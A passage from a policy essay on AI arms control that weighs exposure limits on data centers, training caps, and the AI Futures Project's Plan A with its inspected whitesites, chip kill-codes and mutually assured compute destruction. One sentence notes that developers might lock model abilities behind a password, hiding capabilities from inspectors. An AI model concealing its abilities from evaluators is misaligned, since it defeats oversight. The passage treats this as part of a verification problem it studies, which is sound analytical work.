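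Rivals can agree on what a training cap of 10^26 FLOP means, even though it becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. A threat to attack in response to "bids for dominance" stays more closely tied to the danger, but each government has to decide for itself when a bid has begun.

If progress is slow, a government making that decision would have to compare its rival's AI abilities with its own. Delaney argues that the gap between the two countries matters more than the absolute level of ability, because China is unlikely to be overpowered if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. Measuring that gap takes more than counting training computation. Barnett and Scher point out that even if a government obtained a rival's model, the developers might have locked some abilities behind a password, and nobody knows how to establish the most a model can do. In this case, a government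 may therefore need to know more to rely on exposure without a cap than to rely on a cap.

Mazarr is more hopeful about slow progress. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others, so that no country gains complete dominance at a single moment. Neither side would then have a strong reason to attack, and an exposure limit would make little difference. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a small lead could become a very large one once AI systems do the research. If they are right, the dangerous change might come after rivals had long been used to doing nothing.

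### What the wish for inspections concedes

Hendrycks and colleagues ask for inspections that can tell dangerous projects from consumer services, and so accept that knowing a site's location is not enough. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe transparency and verification as "prerequisites for enforcing finer-grained restrictions".

A stable version of MAIM needs inspectors who can tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so it cannot be checked entirely from space. The inspectors might not need to measure each training run precisely, but they would need access to the same buildings and many of the same records as inspectors verifying limits on training, and the host would have similar reasons to fear spying.

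Telling a chatbot from a large automated research project is easier than verifying a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, which a large site could exceed in hours. A government that feared only giant projects could therefore accept much coarser inspections. But a cap high enough to restrict only giant projects would also be easier to verify, so part of this advantage comes from the size of the projects rather than from exposure.

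### What an attack could achieve

Even with perfect information, a government would still need an attack that works, and Abecassis expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers monitor training closely and can return to an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the policy exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects but both kept making progress, though he calls this a limited sample.

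Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not have to prevent superintelligence to be useful. Repeated sabotage could slow a determined rival, make it spend money on protection and push it toward less risky methods. They hope this would give states some years to build a more verifiable system.

If each attack gains only a few months, though, the attacker needs more information, because it has to find out where the work has resumed and attack again. A single warning from a defector would not be enough. The target would also have good reason to hide its next project, and might no longer feel bound by the exposure limit.

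Governments may never attack a rival's AI sites. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* examines three scenarios and finds the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that states are relatively more likely to attack to preserve their own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's monopoly, which is the purpose of attacks under MAIM. These findings concern war, so they are weaker evidence about covert sabotage.

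In December 2025, Delaney estimated the probability of each step in the argument, given the steps before it. He assumed that the United States leads and China makes the threats.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
| China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
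| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three estimates gives about 25 percent. These are one author's judgments, and others would choose different figures. Mazarr, for example, reports that according to most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage, which suggests a lower figure for the first step.

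The estimates also help separate the value of information from the value of exposure. Better information would mainly affect the first two steps, since China has to recognize the danger and know when to act. Making both certain would raise the total to 60 percent. Exposure would mainly affect the last two steps, because attacks on open sites do more damage and leave the United States less able to continue. Making both of those certain would raise the total to 70 percent. But reaching 70 percent would require China to act without fail on whatever it knew, and China could not learn from an exposure limit which data center to attack, or when.

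## Exposure before training limits, or together with them

Inspectors verifying a training cap could tell a government what its rival's data centers were doing, but they could not stop a forbidden training run. Premise 4, that a verified cap would make exposure unnecessary, is wrong if enforcing a cap requires exposure, or if exposure can protect both sides in the years before anyone can verify a cap.

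### A capability ceiling backed by destruction

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, combines the two promises in a single deal called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story and describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China make the deal in 2029, and it delays superintelligence until 2040.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones. The project expects them to find 98.5 percent of those existing chips. As Astral Codex Ten explains, they then move the chips to licensed data centers called whitesites, where each side's auditors can inspect the other side's sites. Companies keep training models there, but below a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s the governments hold the ceiling at about the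 level of the best human experts and use AIs at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

Monitoring would be very thorough. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, says he wants developers to publish the logs of their research data centers as the work happens, while keeping customers' conversations private. If auditors came only once a month, a company would have a month to break the rules after each visit. Auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research, whereas rival companies reading the logs would have a strong incentive to spot it. The equipment would cost several billion dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

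Even with all this monitoring, each country would be able to destroy the data centers that the other builds after the deal, under a proposed arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects the staff to wreck the chips rather than let a rival have them. Each chip would also stop working unless it regularly received a code from the rival country.

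Plan A goes well beyond Clause A, which only requires a state to leave its sites unburied and undefended. It also avoids a weakness of that clause, because neither side has to guess whether its missiles would get through. Kokotajlo hopes that seizing a site in Mongolia would be much less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centers in northern Virginia.

### Why monitoring is not enough

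Plan A holds back software but lets the number of chips grow, so a collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous every year. Forethought infers this from the project's own estimates. Total compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to the start of 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make a burst of AI self-improvement about five times as fast.

> Speed-up = 5^n, where n is the number of tenfold increases in compute since 2030

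By 2033, n is 2 and the speed-up is 25, so a year-long burst takes about two weeks. By 2040, n is 4 and the speed-up is 625, so the same burst takes less than a day.

Monitoring cannot prevent this. If a government expels the inspectors and tells its companies to go ahead, the world will know about the breach, but the chips will still be there. Destroying the data centers built since the deal would leave both countries with roughly the chips they had before it, and a burst would again take something like a year. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives the deal about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

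Destroying data centers would not fully restore the earlier situation. If the deal collapsed in 2035, both sides would have the chips of 2029 but the methods of 2035, because under Plan A companies publish new algorithms even when the governments forbid their use. A state that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden algorithms at once. It might also have copied its best models elsewhere before losing its data centers.

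Exposure to attack would matter much less under a cap that freezes compute than under one that lets it grow. Forethought leans toward starting with a ban on new data centers and chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. A state that abandoned such a deal would need time to build more hardware before it could race any faster. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. He prefers Plan A, which lets compute grow, partly because a government can destroy a data center but can't undo the discovery of an algorithm. Plentiful chips would also let developers choose safer methods that need, say, ten times as much computation.

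Plan A also reverses the redundancy argument, according to which states that can verify exposure need little more work to verify a cap. In Plan A, inspectors already know where nearly all the chips are and what they are doing, so checking exposure adds little to their work. It is easy to confirm that a data center is in Mongolia. The codes are harder to rely on because a cheating state might secretly disable the mechanism that stops the chips, but the two sides could test that mechanism at sites their inspectors already visit.

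### Whether a government would carry out the threat

Suppose China breaks the deal. If the United States destroys China's new data centers, China will presumably destroy America's. Forethought points out that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is discouraging here. Fear of retaliation stops a nuclear power from attacking, and in this case it would stop the United States from punishing the breach. A government that simply compared the losses would follow a rule like this one:

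> Destroy the rival's data centers if chance of disaster × loss from disaster > loss from retaliation

If retaliation would do a tenth as much harm as the disaster, the government should retaliate once it thinks the chance of disaster is above 10 percent. If the economy later depends on AI so heavily that retaliation would do half as much harm as the disaster, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and a rival could run much riskier projects without provoking retaliation.

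These invented figures assume the best case for the threat, in which destroying the data centers would prevent the disaster completely. Forethought argues that a government would also have to destroy the rival's chip factories and AI-run industry, because otherwise the rival could quickly rebuild. In the later years of Plan A, these targets would make up most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo accepts that destroying data centers would have an enormous cost, and he wants it to, so that nobody does it over a tariff. He also accepts that a government might not dare to act. In his example, a new American president believes that companies have found a safe path to superintelligence. Other countries are unconvinced but not frightened enough to act, so the United States goes ahead. Kokotajlo still considers this much better than the present race, because everyone would have had years to study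 and criticize the research.

Destroying both countries' exposed compute would leave China further behind the United States. In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute and China has 20 percent. According to Forethought, both would also keep stored chips outside the rival's reach, divided roughly as compute was before the deal, with 80 percent American and 8 percent Chinese. If only those chips survived, America's advantage over China would rise from less than two to one to ten to one. China therefore has a reason not to attack even when the danger is real.

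*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the plan, led to a discussion of the opposite worry, that China might decide its economy depends less on AI chips than America's does and destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Which side would gain depends on whether one counts chips or the whole economy, and it could change over the decade. In either case, a government might use the arrangement for reasons unrelated to dangerous AI.

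The critique's main objection is that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In the scenario for 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. Governments would have to manage such disputes without an agreed red line and with most of their new data centers at stake.

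A member of the Plan A team replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The team still thinks openness and mutual vulnerability would be better than no agreement. That may be true, but a government could also compare Plan A with a cap enforced by tariffs and a cutoff of new chips. Such a cap would take effect more slowly but would put much less at risk.

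### Pressure to strike first

In a July 2026 critique, Friedman warns that exposed data centers might make a crisis worse. Nuclear forces can deter because enough of them would survive an attack to strike back, whereas data centers within a rival's reach would be valuable but could not survive. In a crisis, each side might seize or destroy the other's sites before losing its own, or do so in response to a false alarm.

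The strength of this pressure would depend on the means of destruction. With data centers in Mongolia and Canada, a state could gain by moving first. Forethought imagines a defector disrupting its rival's military operations and landing troops to protect its own data centers. With the codes, a state would gain much less by moving first, because it cannot easily force its rival to keep sending them. If the chips could restart once the codes resumed, a false alarm might set work back a few days and leave the data centers intact. But a defector might find a way to restart its chips without the codes, which is a reason to want the physical arrangement as well.

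A modest exposure limit, under which states leave their declared sites unburied, would add less pressure than Plan A. It would give neither side a new means of attack, and the largest data centers are already in the open. But it would still keep a state from protecting them if relations got worse.

Friedman also argues that monitoring can show whether a state has broken a rule, but cannot give it a reason to keep the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive to Beijing but hard for Washington to accept. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look like containment to Beijing, and better inspection would not remove that conflict.

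Exposure gives a state a reason to stay in the deal, since it could lose all its new data centers if it left. But a government deciding whether to join would count the same penalty as a reason not to. The arrangement may therefore make an agreement both more durable and harder to reach.

Plan A also needs countries willing to host the data centers, and Friedman objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could take their place, and that some would welcome the money and the influence over AI that come with the data centers. That influence complicates the plan, because the host could then threaten to destroy the chips too.

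### Gathering chips for inspectors

A strict cap on training can also achieve much of what an exposure limit would, as a side effect. The lowest training cap that Koopmanschap and Barten review, 10^24 FLOP, comes from a draft treaty intended to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Under the draft, states would gather their chips in declared sites, mainly so that inspectors could monitor them, but this would also make the chips easier to shut down or destroy.

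Suppose a state has 2 million H100-equivalents in 200 data centers of 10,000 each, and every site needs ten inspectors whatever its size. The agreement would need 2,000 inspectors, and a rival would have to hit 200 targets to stop all the work. Moving the chips to 20 sites of 100,000 each would reduce the number of inspectors to 200 and the number of targets to 20.

Inspectors could verify a cap without this move, but doing so would take far more resources. A state that accepted the move to ease inspection would already meet most of Clause A's requirements on dispersal, the part of an exposure limit that satellites cannot check. The chip records needed to show that the state had gathered nearly all its chips would help verify both the cap and the exposure limit.

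Hendrycks and colleagues want AI data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, but the draft treaty does not require remote sites. Distance matters little if inspectors will switch off the chips, and requiring it would mean building new data centers before anyone could move the chips. But if the host state expelled the inspectors, a rival would have to consider bombing a data center in a suburb. Gathering chips therefore makes a shutdown easier wherever the sites are, but it makes the threat of attack more believable only if they are remote.

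### Exposure as scaffolding

Hendrycks and Khoja describe deterrence as "scaffolding" for agreements that states can enforce, and they do not expect a verified agreement to come first. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives rivals a reason to negotiate and slows the race while engineers develop better inspections. Once the agreement exists, the threat remains as a penalty for breaking it. An exposure limit would keep the threat believable until the agreement exists.

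The case for such an interval depends on workload verification not being ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch off their data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check the halt. Better monitoring would allow the sites to run again. So states that want an agreement now can choose between a shutdown, which also stops the chatbots and weather forecasts that run in the data centers, and an exposure limit, which lets the data centers keep running.

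Letting all AI workloads run becomes more dangerous the longer limits are delayed. If workload verification takes five years to develop and the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, there will be almost a hundred times as much compute when a cap begins. By the conversion Forethought uses for Plan A, a burst of self-improvement would then be about 25 times as fast. Five years of exposure alone would create about the same danger as the first three years of Plan A, but without the capability ceiling meant to contain it.

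A rough limit on training might also be possible much sooner than a precise one. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then, if China races ahead, seek a deal with it. He suggests requiring companies to use 80 percent of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20 percent for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He thinks officials could check such a coarse split fairly easily, and guesses that it would slow progress by 25 to 50 percent.

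These figures are tentative, as Kokotajlo says, and China would have little reason to trust an American regulator's word. But he thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American methods, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the first step toward a cap could come before an exposure limit.

The AI Futures Project wants researchers to write detailed scenarios for competing proposals, including *Superintelligence Strategy*, because none has been worked out in public nearly as thoroughly as Plan A. A scenario for the scaffolding argument would have to show how the threat of sabotage would lead rivals to allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja give a motive for allowing them, but the rivals would still have to build an inspection system.

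### What a training cap could inherit

An exposure limit would require states to set up some of that system. The table is based on a full version of the limit, with rules on declaration, hardening and dispersal.

| What an exposure limit would create | How useful it would be under a training cap |
|---|---|
| Records of where new chips go | Fully |
| Declarations of sites and their chips | Mostly, though a low cap would need declarations of much smaller sites |
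| Rules for visits | For entering the building, but not for reading code or logs |
| Satellite pictures of declared sites | For estimating the most computation a site could perform |
| Methods for judging walls and air defenses | Hardly at all |

The chip records are the most valuable thing to carry over because states cannot easily reconstruct them later. If inspectors began tracking every new chip in 2027 and compute grew 2.5-fold a year, older chips would provide only about 1 percent of total compute by 2032, so they would matter much less than they do now even if a state had hidden many of them. If tracking began in 2032 instead, inspectors would have to search for chips from a stock with almost a hundred times as much compute.

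But states don't need chip records for the modest promise that satellites can verify, which is to leave declared sites unburied and without fixed defenses. They could also track chips without promising to leave any sites exposed. The best argument for starting with an exposure limit is therefore largely an argument for starting to track chips.

A training cap would also require records that exposure limits don't produce. To apply a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP to an existing model, auditors have to know how much training it has already received. If developers spend five years training models at exposed but unmonitored sites, they could later make up those models' training histories.

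Negotiators could reduce this problem cheaply by requiring developers to deposit hashes of their training records from the first day. Auditors could check the records against the hashes years later, once the two sides had a data center they both trusted, and would detect any changes developers had made since the deposit.

How exposure inspections would change a government's attitude to later inspections is harder to predict. A government that has let foreign inspectors measure its roofs for five years might find it easier to let them inspect the computers inside. Or it might come to see the wall of the data hall as the proper limit of inspection, because the first agreement ruled out looking at what the chips were doing.

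Nuclear history gives some support to the hopeful view. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to verify their 1972 agreements, and in 1987 they signed a missile treaty that placed inspectors outside each other's factories. The move from satellites to inspectors took fifteen years, and missiles changed far less in that time than AI does in two years.

### Whether the first step would delay the next

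A stopgap can also use up the political effort that a better agreement needs. Leaders who signed an agreement to keep AI sites exposed could say they had dealt with the danger, and officials who might have designed a training cap would spend their time arguing about walls and interceptors. The partial test ban of 1963 ended most of the fallout that had alarmed the public, and the treaty banning all tests did not follow until 1996.

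However, in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, so waiting for a full ban on nuclear tests might have left them with no treaty. They could also have made the partial ban temporary, as they did with their 1972 freeze on missile launchers, which was set to last five years while they negotiated a fuller agreement. An exposure limit that expired after a few years would force governments to return to the subject, though they might just renew it.

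Another objection is that a state willing to leave its data centers open to attack should also be willing to accept a cap. This objection is persuasive when the exposure is on the scale of Plan A. A government that would build its new data centers next door to its rival, or let that rival switch off its chips, has accepted more danger than inspectors usually pose. It is hard to imagine that government still refusing to discuss what it trains, and Plan A does not propose exposure without training limits.

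The objection is much weaker against a promise not to bury data centers. Great powers can already hit each other's sites, and burial is slow and expensive, so a government would give up little by making this promise. A cap on training would hold back its companies every day, and verifying the cap would show inspectors how its laboratories work. The government could easily agree not to bury data centers years before it accepted a cap. But this also limits the promise's value, because a state that had no plans to build a bunker wouldn't have to change anything.

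Friedman would build up arms control gradually, through narrow obligations, limited inspections, reversible concessions, and notice periods before withdrawal. A promise not to bury data centers fits that approach well and has a built-in notice period, because a state that abandons it needs years to build a large underground data center, and its existing sites stay exposed to attack in the meantime. By contrast, a state that abandons a training cap can start a forbidden run the same day. A rule against dispersing chips would give less warning than a rule against burying data centers, because a state could move chips into ordinary warehouses much sooner than it could build underground.
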